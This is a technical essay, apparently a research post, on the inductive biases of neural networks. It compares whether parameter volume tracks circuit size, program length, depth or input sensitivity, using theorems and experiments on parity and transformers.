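The counting argument assumes that unused parameters can take any value, but in a fully connected network most of the reduction in volume can come from stopping unused neurons from interfering. Of the 12,021 parameters that the example fixes, only 1,131 belong to the teacher. The other 10,890 must be zero to keep idle neurons from affecting the output. Random weights are rarely zero, and Gaussian weights are never exactly zero, so requiring these zeros greatly reduces the volume.

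Suppose a single neuron has 100 binary inputs, its weights and bias are uniform between −1 and 1, and it outputs 1 when the weighted sum plus the bias is positive. To compute "copy x₁", the first weight has to exceed the sum of the absolute values of the other 99, and the bias has to fall in an interval whose length is the difference. The probability is exactly 1/(4 × 101!), or about 2⁻⁵³³, which corresponds to 533 bits. A circuit for the same function needs no gates, and specifying which input to copy takes 7 bits. Nearly all of the neuron's 533 bits come from making it ignore the other 99 inputs.

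A layer of 100 such neurons that copies a 100-bit string takes about 53,000 bits, while a list of the 100 wires takes only 700. The number of gates, or even of wires, is therefore a poor estimate of how many bits a function takes. Volume still favors simple functions, though. "Copy x₁" is far more probable than the average function a single neuron can compute, since there are more than 2^4,900 of those.

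Larger circuits have the same problem. A circuit with 1,000 gates spread evenly over 10 layers, and two wires going into each gate, has 2,000 wires. A fully connected teacher with the same neurons has about 100,000 weights, and the bound counts all of them. In general, for s gates spread evenly over L layers, the bound counts about s²/L parameters, before including any idle neurons in the student.

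In some architectures, switching off a neuron constrains fewer parameters. Buzaglo and colleagues also study networks in which each neuron has an extra parameter that multiplies its summed input. Several common training techniques add such a parameter. Setting it and the bias to zero switches the neuron off whatever its other weights are, so this constrains two parameters, however many neurons it feeds.

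| What the bound counts in the example | Parameters | Bits | Training examples for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher alone | 1,131 | 4,524 | about 31,000 |
| Student with scaled neurons | 5,112 | 20,448 | about 142,000 |
| Plain student | 12,021 | 48,084 | about 333,000 |
| Every parameter of the plain student | 1,103,001 | 4,412,004 | about 31 million |

These figures are upper limits, because there are other ways to keep a neuron inactive. The most common activation function, ReLU, outputs 0 whenever its summed input is negative. A sufficiently negative bias therefore switches a neuron off, and its outgoing weights can then take any value.

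Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, use this for networks with continuous parameters. They prove that if the inputs are bounded and a smaller ReLU network generated the data, the learning coefficient is at most half the number of parameters in that smaller network. The learner can have any number of extra neurons and, unlike in Buzaglo's theorem, extra layers. Idle neurons don't raise the bound because switching them off only requires some parameters to be negative. That condition doesn't get stricter as the allowed error shrinks, whereas the active weights have to match their targets more closely.

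Idle neurons still affect the constant factor in the volume, which the learning coefficient leaves out. Nagayasu and Watanabe switch off an idle neuron by making its bias and its weights from the inputs or active neurons negative. If positive and negative values are equally likely, this takes 101 bits for each idle neuron in the first hidden layer of the example and 11 bits for each in the second, about 111,000 bits in total. The learning coefficient is at most 566, so halving the error takes at most 566 bits, and it would take almost 200 halvings to reach that total. Switching off the idle neurons may actually take far fewer bits, since a large negative bias can outweigh some positive weights.

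In the 2025 post *Proof idea*, Bushnaq suggested that for networks without recurrence, meaning those that don't reuse their weights over successive steps, the learning coefficient should relate to "something more like circuit complexity than program complexity". The suggestion came from an early proof sketch, which also uses large negative biases to switch off unneeded neurons. At finite precision this loses a little volume, because it excludes the few weights large enough to switch a neuron back on. In the comments, the mathematician Daniel Murfet objected that such constructions only put an upper limit on the learning coefficient. For example, a network that stores its information with error correction may have a coefficient lower than the number of bits it uses. Bushnaq accepted that the relationship is an inequality.

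### Circuit size and the smallest norm

*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2026) links circuit size to the size of a residual network's weights, with bounds in both directions. In a residual network, each layer adds its result to a running total. Jacot measures the size of the weights with a norm R, which is roughly the sum of the parameters' absolute values, each multiplied by how strongly the output depends on that parameter. The rigorous version of R uses more complicated multipliers.

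A network with a small R can lose most of its connections with little added error. We can delete connections at random, giving important ones a better chance of being kept, and enlarge the remaining ones to compensate. About (R/ε)² connections are then enough to keep the error below ε. Each connection can be simulated with a modest number of gates, so the function has a circuit of about (R/ε)² gates, apart from logarithmic factors.

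Jacot converts a circuit into a network by replacing AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum, and NOT with a change of sign. A few neurons can compute each of these. The norm of the resulting network is roughly proportional to the number of gates, counted in a way that also penalises depth.

Turning a circuit of s gates into a network and back can therefore produce a circuit of about s² gates. Even a learner that found the smallest possible norm would only be guaranteed a circuit of at most about this size, so it might end up with the equivalent of a million gates where 1,000 would do. In the full theorem, if the number of gates needed for error ε grows like ε^(−ω), the norm grows like ε^(1−ω), apart from small corrections. A norm that grows like this only guarantees a circuit of about ε^(−2ω) gates. Both directions of the conversion also involve how abruptly the function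 changes with its input.

Jacot suspects the square may be needed only for functions whose intermediate steps are very irregular, because R also penalises irregularity inside the network. For chains of smooth functions, the gap nearly closes.

This result is about the smallest norm with which a network can compute a function, which is different from the function's volume. Idle weights of zero add nothing to the norm, however many there are, but requiring thousands of weights to be zero greatly reduces the volume. Buzaglo and colleagues show the same difference with padded descriptions. Every full-length description has the same probability, so picking the single most probable one doesn't favour short descriptions, while drawing one at random strongly favours them. Jacot's bound is more relevant to training that pushes the weights down, though ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of their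 squares rather than R.

According to Jacot, a learner that looks for the smallest circuit does worse than one that looks for the shortest program when the solution's runtime is much longer than its description.

### How far circuits and programs can part

Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2022), in *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks*, quantify that disadvantage. They compare two learners that each pick the shortest description that fits the training examples, one using Turing machine programs and the other using circuits. Their results for circuits also hold for neural networks without repeated weights, described as a list of operations and connections. They define the gain from using programs as the number of examples the circuit learner needs divided by the number the program learner needs, for the function that makes this ratio largest.

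The comparison concerns shortest descriptions, so it applies to volume only if a function's negative log volume behaves like the length of its shortest description. If it does, the same number of examples applies to volume, because Buzaglo and colleagues note that picking the fitting function with the most volume takes about as many examples as drawing one at random.

Without a time limit on the programs, the gain is at least on the order of 2^n/n for inputs of n bits. Pinon and colleagues use a variant of the contrived function that no feasible circuit computes, chosen so that small circuits can't even approximate it. A program of fixed length computes this function, so the number of examples the program learner needs doesn't grow with n, while the circuit learner needs exponentially many.

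If the programs have to finish within about n^c steps, the gap is much smaller. Converting such a program into a circuit lengthens its description by a factor of at most about n^c log² n, which also limits the gain that their standard guarantee can establish. They also show that, under the same guarantee, programs are never worse than circuits by more than a constant factor.

Parity shows that the gain can be nearly proportional to n even for fast programs. One short program computes parity for every n, but a circuit has to read all n bits. Given far fewer than n examples, the circuit learner can fit them with a circuit that doesn't read every bit. Flipping an unread bit changes the parity but not the circuit's answer, so the circuit is right on exactly half of all inputs.

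Pinon and colleagues left open whether the gain for polynomial-time programs can grow faster than n, and they explain why the question is hard. If it can, and the standard guarantee is enough to show it, then some problem that a program can solve in polynomial time needs circuits of more than linear size. At the time, nobody had proved such a lower bound even for NP, the larger class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If the gain can't grow faster than n, then P ≠ NP. They also show that the gain grows faster than n if some function that takes exponential time to compute needs circuits of exponential size, a common assumption in research on whether algorithms need randomness.

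Description length and circuit size give fairly similar answers for programs that finish quickly, so which of them volume follows matters mainly for long-running programs. For example, if the scrambling rule on 100 bits is applied a million times and has no shortcut, its circuit has about 100 million gates, and the counting argument can't guarantee a volume above 2^(−100,000,000) even at one bit per gate. But the program is only a few lines long, so the coding theorem allows a volume as large as 2^(−1,000) or so. Neither argument shows where between those two numbers the true volume lies.

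## The case that depth and runtime matter

When the scrambling rule is applied a million times, each application needs the result of the one before. A count of gates doesn't capture this dependence, but a network with 50 layers can perform only a small number of successive steps. If the rule has no shortcut, no 50-layer network of feasible width can compute the result, so the function has zero volume in the parameter space of such networks, regardless of what the coding theorem allows.

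This limits which functions fit into a network. It doesn't imply that, among the functions that fit, those needing few layers have more volume than those needing many. If they did, volume would measure serial depth as well as size, but that claim needs separate evidence.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Much of the recent theory about depth concerns the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer passes a sequence of symbols through a stack of layers, and each layer can update every position using information from other positions. A longer input adds parallel work within each layer but doesn't add layers.

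Theorists therefore compare transformers to a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it for every input length n, using a number of gates that grows only polynomially with n. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer with fixed depth and about log n bits of precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proofs replace each layer with a small circuit of fixed depth, which needs majority gates to average over positions. Because the transformer has a fixed number of layers, stacking these circuits gives another circuit of fixed depth.

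Extra width doesn't help much. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with the input length.

A good test is to follow a series of n shuffles of five objects and give their final order. Doing the shuffles one at a time takes n steps. But two neighbouring shuffles can be combined into one, so a network can halve the list in each round by combining all the pairs at once. This way, 1,024 shuffles take only 10 rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer whose layers repeat about log₂ n times can solve this problem, and any other that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve in one pass over the input. Such a transformer can also tell whether two points in a graph are connected, because each round doubles the length of the paths it has checked. Assuming some standard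 conjectures, a transformer of fixed depth can't solve the shuffle problem or the graph problem for inputs of every length.

The conjectures matter because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, as Kolaitis and Sengupta point out. The limit also concerns inputs of unbounded length. Without repeated layers, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for shuffles takes 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, so 32 layers are enough for 64 shuffles and 80 layers are enough for 262,144. Eighty layers are also enough to determine connectivity in a graph with two billion points.

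Depth is a tighter constraint on problems that don't break up into parallel parts. One example is computing a circuit's output when the circuit is part of the input. Even a transformer whose depth grows like log n can't do this in general, unless every problem solvable in polynomial time has a fast parallel solution, which most theorists doubt. The scrambling rule belongs with these problems if it has no shortcut.

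Trained networks show this limit much as the theory predicts. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million sequences of shuffles and recorded how far into a sequence each model stayed at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers. With the depth fixed at six layers, doubling the width added only about seven shuffles. By these fits, a 24-layer network can follow about 310 shuffles, and a six-layer network would need a width of about 2^49 to do the same. That width is a huge extrapolation, since the widest network they tried had a width of 1,024.

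This applies to a single pass through the network. A language model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back gets more serial steps from the same layers. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a polynomial number of written steps is enough to solve every problem solvable in polynomial time, but a model that writes only about log n steps stays inside TC⁰.

A function that takes many serial steps to compute can still have some volume in a shallow network if the network is wide enough to compute it in fewer steps. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) prove in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that one hidden layer of 2^(n−1) neurons can compute any Boolean function of n bits. The construction uses one neuron for each input whose output is 1, or for each input whose output is 0 if those are fewer. That takes at most 64 neurons for 7 bits,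 but up to 2^99 for 100 bits. Depth therefore affects volume through size, because removing layers can make the smallest implementation of a function far larger.

### Why volume is not a speed prior

A speed prior is a probability distribution over programs that favours fast ones. In the version Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, a program's weight falls with its length and halves each time its running time doubles. Levin's measure leads to a similar prior.

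A feedforward network does the same amount of arithmetic for every parameter setting. The 7-input network with two hidden layers of 40 neurons performs 1,920 multiplications per input, whether it computes a constant or parity. No setting finishes early, so a function can't gain parameter volume by being quick to compute.

Long computations are penalized in such a network because of their size. Without weight sharing, every step needs its own parameters. Going from 10 to 20 applications of the scrambling rule on 100 bits takes about 1,000 extra gates. Even at one bit per gate, the volume that the counting argument guarantees falls by a factor of 2^1,000, whereas doubling the runtime adds only one bit under a speed prior. If volume follows circuit size, it is closer to the KT measure, which counts runtime in full rather than its logarithm.

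Parameter volume also differs from a speed prior when a computation is too long for the network. The speed prior still gives some weight to any program that eventually halts, however slow, but a function the network cannot represent has zero volume.

### A network that measures the length of formulas

For one small network, we can work out exactly which kind of size determines the volume. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) studies a network with a single hidden layer whose settings correspond one to one with logical formulas, apart from the order of the neurons. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), gives the full derivation.

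Each weight from an input to a hidden neuron is 1, −1 or 0. For the neuron to fire, every input with weight 1 has to be 1 and every input with weight −1 has to be 0. Inputs with weight 0 have no effect. The weights also determine the neuron's bias, which is one minus the number of positive weights. With weights 1, −1 and 0 on three inputs, for example, the bias is 0 and the sum is x₁ − x₂, which is positive only if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. So each hidden neuron is an AND of some inputs and negated inputs, and the output neuron takes the OR of the hidden neurons. A final sign, chosen by a coin flip, can negate the whole formula.

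The length of a formula is the number of times inputs appear in it, which is also the number of nonzero weights in the first layer. Mingard finds that functions with a short formula tend to have exponentially more volume than functions that need a long one.

Parity on 7 bits is the extreme case. As an OR of ANDs it needs 64 terms of seven inputs each, so the formula has a length of 448. In a network with 64 hidden neurons, every neuron must hold a different one of these terms, in any order. The weights have 3^448 possible settings, so

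P(parity) = 64! / 3^448 ≈ 2^(−414).

Mingard's sampling experiment used 4-bit inputs, for which the same calculation gives about 2 in 100 billion. In 100 million random draws, 631 of the 65,536 functions never appeared, including parity.

A one-line program can compute parity, and so can six XOR gates in three layers. Each XOR takes two ANDs and an OR, so a network with more layers would need only about 18 of these gates, plus some NOTs. This network needs 64 ANDs because it has only one layer of them. Its volumes therefore follow the size of the smallest implementation that fits its depth and gates, rather than description length or unrestricted circuit size. The type of gate matters as much as the depth here, since eight threshold gates can compute parity in two layers.

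The table gives the cost of some other functions in the network with 64 hidden neurons, calculated from the same rules.

| Function of 7 bits | Outputs equal to 1, out of 128 | Length of shortest formula | Volume cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of all seven bits | 1 | 7 | about 7 to 13 |
| Copy x₁ | 64 | 1 | about 102 |
| Parity of two bits | 64 | 4 | about 140 |
| Parity of four bits | 64 | 32 | about 213 to 222 |
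| Parity of all seven bits | 64 | 448 | 414 |

Among functions that output 1 half of the time, those with longer formulas are rarer, though rarity increases much more slowly than formula length. But the AND of all seven bits is far more common than a copy of one bit, even though its formula is seven times as long. Any given input satisfies at least one of 64 random ANDs 98% of the time, so their OR is almost always 1, or almost always 0 if negated. Functions with a single exceptional output therefore come up often. Mingard sees the same pattern in the samples, where parity functions are rarer than functions that have equally long formulas but few 1s.

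Spare neurons also behave differently here than in the counting argument for circuits. Because the bias depends on the weights, a large negative bias can't switch a neuron off, so every spare neuron must either have all zero weights or agree with the function being computed. Doubling the hidden layer to 128 neurons therefore raises the number of bits needed for 7-bit parity to at least 649.

The effect of such a small volume can be seen in training. Mingard trained this network with a method that makes random changes to the weights and tends to keep those that fit the training examples better. The network eventually learned parity on up to four of the seven bits, but did no better than chance on six or seven. With a penalty on nonzero weights, which directly penalises the length of the formula, it found the shortest formula for four-bit parity, which has eight terms.

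For seven-bit parity, more training examples made the predictions worse. Mingard explains this with parity on four bits. If the training set is the first half of the truth table, the first bit is always 0, so parity on the other three bits fits perfectly and has a shorter formula than parity on all four. On the second half, the first bit is always 1, so the shorter formula is always wrong.

Ordinary networks of the same width, with continuous weights trained by gradient descent, learned the larger parities more easily. Mingard attributes this to a somewhat weaker bias towards simple functions.

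### Do shallow functions have more volume?

The network of formulas has a fixed depth, so we can't use it to test whether a deeper network would favour shallow functions. The counting argument suggests little preference either way. Suppose that every layer of a student network, including the input, has 1,000 neurons. Each gate of the teacher then fixes 1,001 parameters, whichever layer it is in. A teacher with 100 gates in ten layers of 10 fixes 100,100 parameters. If all 100 gates are in the first layer, each of the other nine layers still needs a neuron to pass the result on, and the total is 109,109. The shallow arrangement fixes slightly more parameters, although both figures are only upper limits on the number that must be fixed.

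In a residual network, a layer can add nothing to the running total, so the choice of layers has a small effect. In a network with 32 layers, a computation with two successive steps can use any of 496 pairs of layers, which saves up to 9 bits. One with 16 steps has about 600 million options, which saves up to 29 bits, while one with 32 steps has only one. This favours middling depths over shallow ones, but a few dozen bits is very little compared with the thousands that the gates require.

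The best theoretical evidence for a preference is in Jacot's theorem relating circuits to the weight norm of residual networks. When Jacot turns a circuit into a network, the limit on the norm doesn't depend on the plain number of gates. It raises the number of gates in each layer to the power 2/3, adds up the results and raises the sum to the power 3/2. For 100 gates this gives:

- 100, if all of them are in one layer
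- about 316, in ten layers of 10
- 1,000, with one gate per layer.

So the measure favours circuits with a few wide layers, and spreading the same gates evenly over L layers multiplies it by √L.

However, Jacot suspects that the power 2/3 is an artifact of the proof or of how the norm is defined. The rigorous norm combines the layers using the same power, but the simpler sum that motivates it does not. In the other direction, from networks to circuits, the theorem uses the plain number of gates. The theorem also concerns the smallest norm, not the volume.

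### Random machines with many layers

Some random machines become more biased towards simple functions as they get deeper, which may be another sign of a preference. Fink (2026) solves one such machine exactly in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*. Every layer has k nodes, and each node computes a random Boolean function of all k nodes in the layer below. A single node at the top gives the output. With k = 2 there are 16 possible functions, and adding layers changes their probabilities as follows.

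| Function of two bits | No layers below the top node | One layer | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two constants | 6.3% | 16.6% | 31.2% |
| AND, OR and six similar functions, each | 6.3% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Copying or negating one input, each | 6.3% | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| XOR and its negation, each | 6.3% | 4.1% | 2.3% |

Fink proves that a function's probability depends only on the number of 1s in its truth table, for any k and any number of layers. Constant functions become more likely with depth and all others become less likely, but this isn't a general preference for simplicity. Copying an input takes no gates, yet it has exactly the same probability as XOR at every depth. AND takes a gate and is more likely than copying.

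Each layer sends every pattern of k bits to a random pattern. Two inputs that land on the same pattern stay identical through every later layer, so they get the same output. With each layer more inputs merge, and the output varies less from input to input. But a random layer is as likely to merge two inputs that differ in every bit as two that differ in only one, so rearranging a function's truth table doesn't change its probability.

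For 7 bits, the roughly 2^124 functions that output 1 on exactly half of the inputs all have the same probability, including parity and copying x₁. Nearly all of these functions have no short program and no small circuit. The machine gives higher probability to truth tables that are nearly all 0s or nearly all 1s.

The machine couldn't have been biased towards shallow computation anyway, because a single node can compute any function of its k inputs, so every function has a depth of one in the machine's own gates. Real neurons are much more limited, and they tend to map similar inputs to similar patterns. An earlier version of Fink's paper mentions unpublished work on a branching machine, in which different nodes read different inputs. Its outputs also had an exponential bias towards simplicity, but that alone doesn't distinguish a bias towards shallow functions from a bias towards bland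 ones.

Fink interprets the result more broadly. A summary of the paper describes greater depth as pushing the outputs towards algorithmic probability, the distribution in the coding theorem, before constant functions dominate. The paper measures a function's complexity by the bits needed to give the number of 1s in its truth table and then identify that table among those with the same number. By this measure, 7-bit parity takes about 131 bits, slightly more than the 128 bits of its full truth table, even though a one-line program can compute it. The agreement with algorithmic probability therefore holds only for functions with no pattern beyond their number of 1s.

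Even this bias is useful only up to a certain depth. After on the order of 2^k layers, the machine almost always computes one of the two constants.

In other random machines, by contrast, adding layers can either reduce or increase the variety of functions, depending on the kind of gates and on what the first layer receives, as Mozeika, Li and Saad (2020) find in *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines*. They also find the same distribution of functions whether each layer has its own random gates or all layers share one set.

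Fink quotes a result that random networks of ReLU neurons end up computing only constants as they get deeper. In Mingard's thesis, by contrast, infinitely deep networks with the smooth activation function tanh and large starting weights are equally likely to compute any function, so no bias is left. Depth can thus strengthen the bias or erase it, depending on whether each layer shrinks or amplifies the differences between inputs.

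## Low sensitivity as the rival explanation

Deep random ReLU networks tend towards constant functions because each layer makes different inputs look more alike. According to another account of parameter volume, which starts from this effect, random networks favour functions whose output seldom changes when the input does. On this account, these functions have short programs and small circuits only as a by-product, because a function that seldom changes takes less to describe.

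### Random neurons favour lopsided functions

A neuron with n binary inputs and no threshold outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ is positive. Its weights can come from any distribution that stays the same when any one weight changes sign, such as a Gaussian centred on zero. Let t be the number of input strings, out of 2^n, on which the neuron outputs 1. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* proves that t is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 2^n − 1, so each value has probability 2^(−n).

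The trick is to draw the sizes of the weights first and their signs afterwards:

1. Fix the sizes. All 2^n patterns of signs are then equally likely. Let A be the sum of the sizes that get a plus sign.
2. Treat an input string as a set S, containing the positions that hold a 1. The neuron fires on S when the positive weights in S outweigh the negative ones.
3. Turn S into another set, S*, by keeping its negative positions and swapping its positive positions for the positive ones it lacks. The sizes in S* add up to less than A exactly when the neuron fires on S.
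4. Each set is the S* of exactly one S. So t is the number of sets whose sizes add up to less than A, which is A's rank among all 2^n possible sums.
5. Ties have probability zero, so the 2^n sign patterns give 2^n different values of A. Each rank comes up exactly once.

With sizes 1, 2 and 4, for example, the possible sums are 0 to 7. The signs +, −, + give A = 5, and the neuron fires on five of the eight strings.

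Every value of t gets the same share of parameter space, but the number of functions dividing that share varies widely. With five inputs, only the constant 0 function has t = 0, so its volume is 1/32. Five functions have t = 1, and 370 have t = 16, where the average volume is about 1 in 12,000. Individual functions with very few or very many 1s therefore have much larger volumes. They are also insensitive, because if only t strings give a 1, at most a fraction 2t/2^n of single-bit flips can change the output.

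A function of n bits that outputs 1 on t strings can be written as an OR of ANDs using at most nt − 1 ANDs and ORs. If it outputs 0 on fewer strings, the formula can list those instead. For seven inputs, t is 0, 1, 2, 126 or 127 with probability 5/128, so about 4% of random neurons compute a function with a formula of at most 13 ANDs and ORs. Fewer than one in a trillion of all functions of seven bits have a formula that short. This argument proves that the bias exists, whereas the coding theorem only limits which functions a biased map can favour.

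Lopsidedness explains some facts that circuit size does not. Neither the constant 0 nor "copy x₁" needs a gate, but with five inputs and uniform weights the constant is 120 times as likely. Lopsidedness can't be the whole explanation, though, because copying one bit is still about three times as likely as the average function with the same number of 1s, and about ten times as likely with Gaussian weights. If the input bits are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, opposite strings always get opposite outputs, so every function outputs 1 on exactly half the inputs. Volumes still vary widely, and the common functions still tend to have lower Lempel-Ziv complexity.

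For networks with more layers, the same paper measures lopsidedness by entropy, which is 1 bit for an even split of 0s and 1s and zero for a constant. It proves that in infinitely wide networks, each added ReLU layer lowers the average entropy or leaves it unchanged, for any set of inputs. This holds for networks with no thresholds or widely varying ones, but with small thresholds it holds only once there are enough layers. Adding linear layers doesn't change the average entropy.

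### Small changes to the input

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, work with very wide networks, Gaussian weights and input bits of −1 or 1. Two inputs that differ in half their bits have a correlation ρ of zero. Without thresholds, each ReLU layer changes the correlation from ρ to

(√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ)·ρ) / π,

which takes it from 0 to 0.32, then 0.49, then 0.60. The chance that the two inputs get the same output rises from 50% with no hidden layer to about 60%, 66% and 71% with one, two and three.

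Inputs that differ in only a few bits start out almost perfectly correlated, and the layers never pull them apart. For 100-bit inputs, a single flip changes the output at most about 6% of the time, compared with 50% for a random truth table. De Palma and colleagues prove two theorems about this:

- From any given string of n bits, the nearest string with a different output is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) flips away, for large n.
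- If one flips bits in a random order, the average number of flips before the output changes grows in proportion to n.

In simulations, it took about n/3 random bit flips to change a network's output on an n-bit input. For a 784-bit input, that is about 260 random flips, compared with about four if the bits are well chosen. For a random truth table, it would take two random flips or one well-chosen flip.

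A rough argument explains the second theorem. The network's output, before rounding to a yes or no, has some typical size. Flipping one of the n input bits changes the output by a random amount of at most about 2/√n times that size. If successive changes are independent, h flips change it by about 2√(h/n) times the typical size, so the change reaches the typical size when h is around n/4.

De Palma and colleagues stress that a function can be simple without being insensitive, even though insensitivity implies simplicity. Parity can be computed by a short program, but its output changes whenever a single input bit is flipped, so its probability in these networks is exponentially small in n. They warn more generally that not every function with a compressible truth table is likely.

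Not every insensitive function is likely, because there are too many of them. For 100-bit inputs, there are 2^(2^90) insensitive functions that use a random table only when the first ten bits are all 1. Their volumes can't add up to more than 1, so their average volume is at most 2^(−2^90). Nearly all common functions may have low sensitivity, but low sensitivity can't determine how common a given function is.

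Some of the insensitivity survives training. De Palma and colleagues trained networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using images of 784 black or white pixels. For random strings of pixels, the smallest number of flips that changed the output stayed close to the predicted 4.3. Correctly classified test images needed about 10 flips, and misclassified ones about 2.

### How the architecture changes the bias

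If insensitivity comes from the way ReLU layers squeeze inputs together, other kinds of layer should favour other functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested this by sampling random networks with two real-valued inputs and plotting their outputs as images. They measured each image's fine detail, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and its Lempel-Ziv complexity.

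ReLU networks produced smooth images at any depth and with any size of weights. With activation functions such as sine waves, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections kept complexity low, as did layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard spread. Multiplying signals together raised complexity, while width made no difference. In untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, the activation function similarly affected how repetitive the generated text was.

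These results are hard to explain by description length alone. Replacing ReLU with a sine wave changes the architecture's description by only a few bits, so the coding-theorem limit on each function's volume barely changes, yet typical functions go from smooth to jagged. The limit still holds, but it leaves most of the bias unexplained. The experiment can't show which property of smooth functions matters, because the three scores rose and fell together.

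Teney and colleagues also trained networks on lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15, with labels that depended on the sum modulo 10, 7 or 4. With a smaller modulus, the label changes more often as the sum increases. ReLU networks fit the training data for all three moduli but generalised only on modulo 10. Some networks with other activation functions generalised on all three once the scale of their signals was tuned, and smaller moduli needed a larger scale.

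In a follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an outer training loop to choose the activation function. For image classification, the loop started from ReLU and arrived at a curve very close to one already in common use. For tabular data, where a small change in an input such as the day of the week can matter a lot, it produced irregular curves that let networks catch up with decision trees. When the task was to predict a digit's value as a number, the more accurate networks computed more variable functions. But on one set of images, networks with equally variable functions differed in accuracy, so the activation function controls other properties besides variability.

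EleutherAI tried to reproduce the pattern with the local-volume estimator of Scherlis and Belrose. If larger weights and extra layers lead to more complex functions, networks with them should have smaller local volumes, but they didn't. When trained on modular addition, networks with similar local volumes also differed in how often they learned the task. The group doubts that a single number can describe a network's bias. The failed reproduction is only weak evidence against *Neural Redshift*, though, because local volume can be small even when P(f) is large.

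### Parity in transformers

Parity has been the main test for transformers too. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared random transformers with random LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one symbol at a time. With weights between −10 and 10, most of the transformers' functions had sensitivity near zero. The LSTMs' functions were more sensitive, but less sensitive than random truth tables. With the smaller starting weights that people use in practice, both kinds of network had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was lower.

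Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace this to attention, the step in which a transformer averages information over all positions. Changing one of n bits moves the average by only about 1/n. To compute parity, the network has to magnify that difference, which layer normalisation can do by dividing by a number close to zero. Even a slight change to the parameters then alters the divisor and ruins the result. They prove that, on long enough inputs, very small random changes to a transformer that computes parity will substantially change its outputs, provided the network is wide relative to its depth. Highly sensitive transformers can therefore occupy only a small volume of parameter space.

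Lack of depth doesn't explain why transformers have difficulty with parity. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) points out that parity is well within TC⁰, yet transformers still benefit from writing out intermediate steps. If a transformer writes down the running parity after each bit, every step depends on just two bits. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, a transformer that did this stayed robust to parameter changes on inputs of around 300 bits.

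Average sensitivity is the wrong measure even here. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) count the strings for which flipping any one bit leaves the output unchanged. They prove that if a function has fewer of these strings than a certain power of the input length n as n grows, the parameters that compute it at every length have zero volume. The power depends on the network's width and depth.

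| Function | Flips that change the output, on average | Strings that no single flip affects | Volume in transformers, over all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | 1 | none | zero |
| Majority | about 0.8√n | nearly all | positive, by conjecture |
| Parity | n | none | zero |

Copying the first bit is less sensitive on average than majority, but of the two, only copying has zero volume. The theorem is about unlimited input lengths, though, and transformers learn to copy a bit perfectly well at the lengths people test. It also assumes that layer normalisation can divide by numbers arbitrarily close to zero. Implementations usually prevent this by adding a small positive number, and Kövér and colleagues show that only constant functions then work at every length. Zero volume in this sense is therefore weak evidence of how common a function is at 20 or 100 bits.

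### What trained networks choose

A preference for insensitive functions can lead a trained network to the wrong answer. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, randomly flipped some input bits in the training data and kept the original labels. Transformers could still learn the parity of 4 bits out of 20, and did so more often than LSTMs. But they usually failed on random functions of a few bits, especially when the best predictor for the noisy inputs was less sensitive than the true function.

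*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that something besides sensitivity plays a role. Paren trained transformers and fully connected networks on the parity of half the input bits, without specifying which half. With 16-bit inputs, both learned the function perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible strings.

The parity function has a sensitivity of exactly 1/2, the same as a typical random truth table, though it takes only seven XOR gates or one line of code. Much less sensitive functions fit the same examples. One outputs 1 on the roughly 4,000 training strings labelled 1 and 0 everywhere else, so at most about 12% of bit flips change its output. A learner that simply minimised sensitivity would therefore not learn the parity, but both kinds of network did. The networks were trained rather than drawn at random, so gradient descent may have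 contributed to this result.

The two architectures differed on larger problems. With 80,000 examples, the fully connected networks succeeded at 22 bits. The transformers, given a fixed number of training steps, did worse with 80,000 examples than with 8,000, and with fresh examples at every step they failed beyond 10 bits. Slow training explained most of this poor performance. On 18 bits and 80,000 examples, they reached only 51% accuracy even on the training data, but ten times as many steps brought them to 100% on new data. When Paren made some labels wrong, the transformers did better than the fully connected networks, which tended to memorise the errors. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so attention may not account for all of these differences.

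### Parity in the network's own code

Supporters of the other accounts can reply that parity needs a long description only in the code natural to these networks. This reply works better for circuit size than for description length. Parity's probability is exponentially small in n, so the code length implied by its volume grows at least in proportion to n. The number of XOR gates also grows in proportion to n, but the length of parity's program hardly grows at all. As with copying, no choice of universal machine can close that gap.

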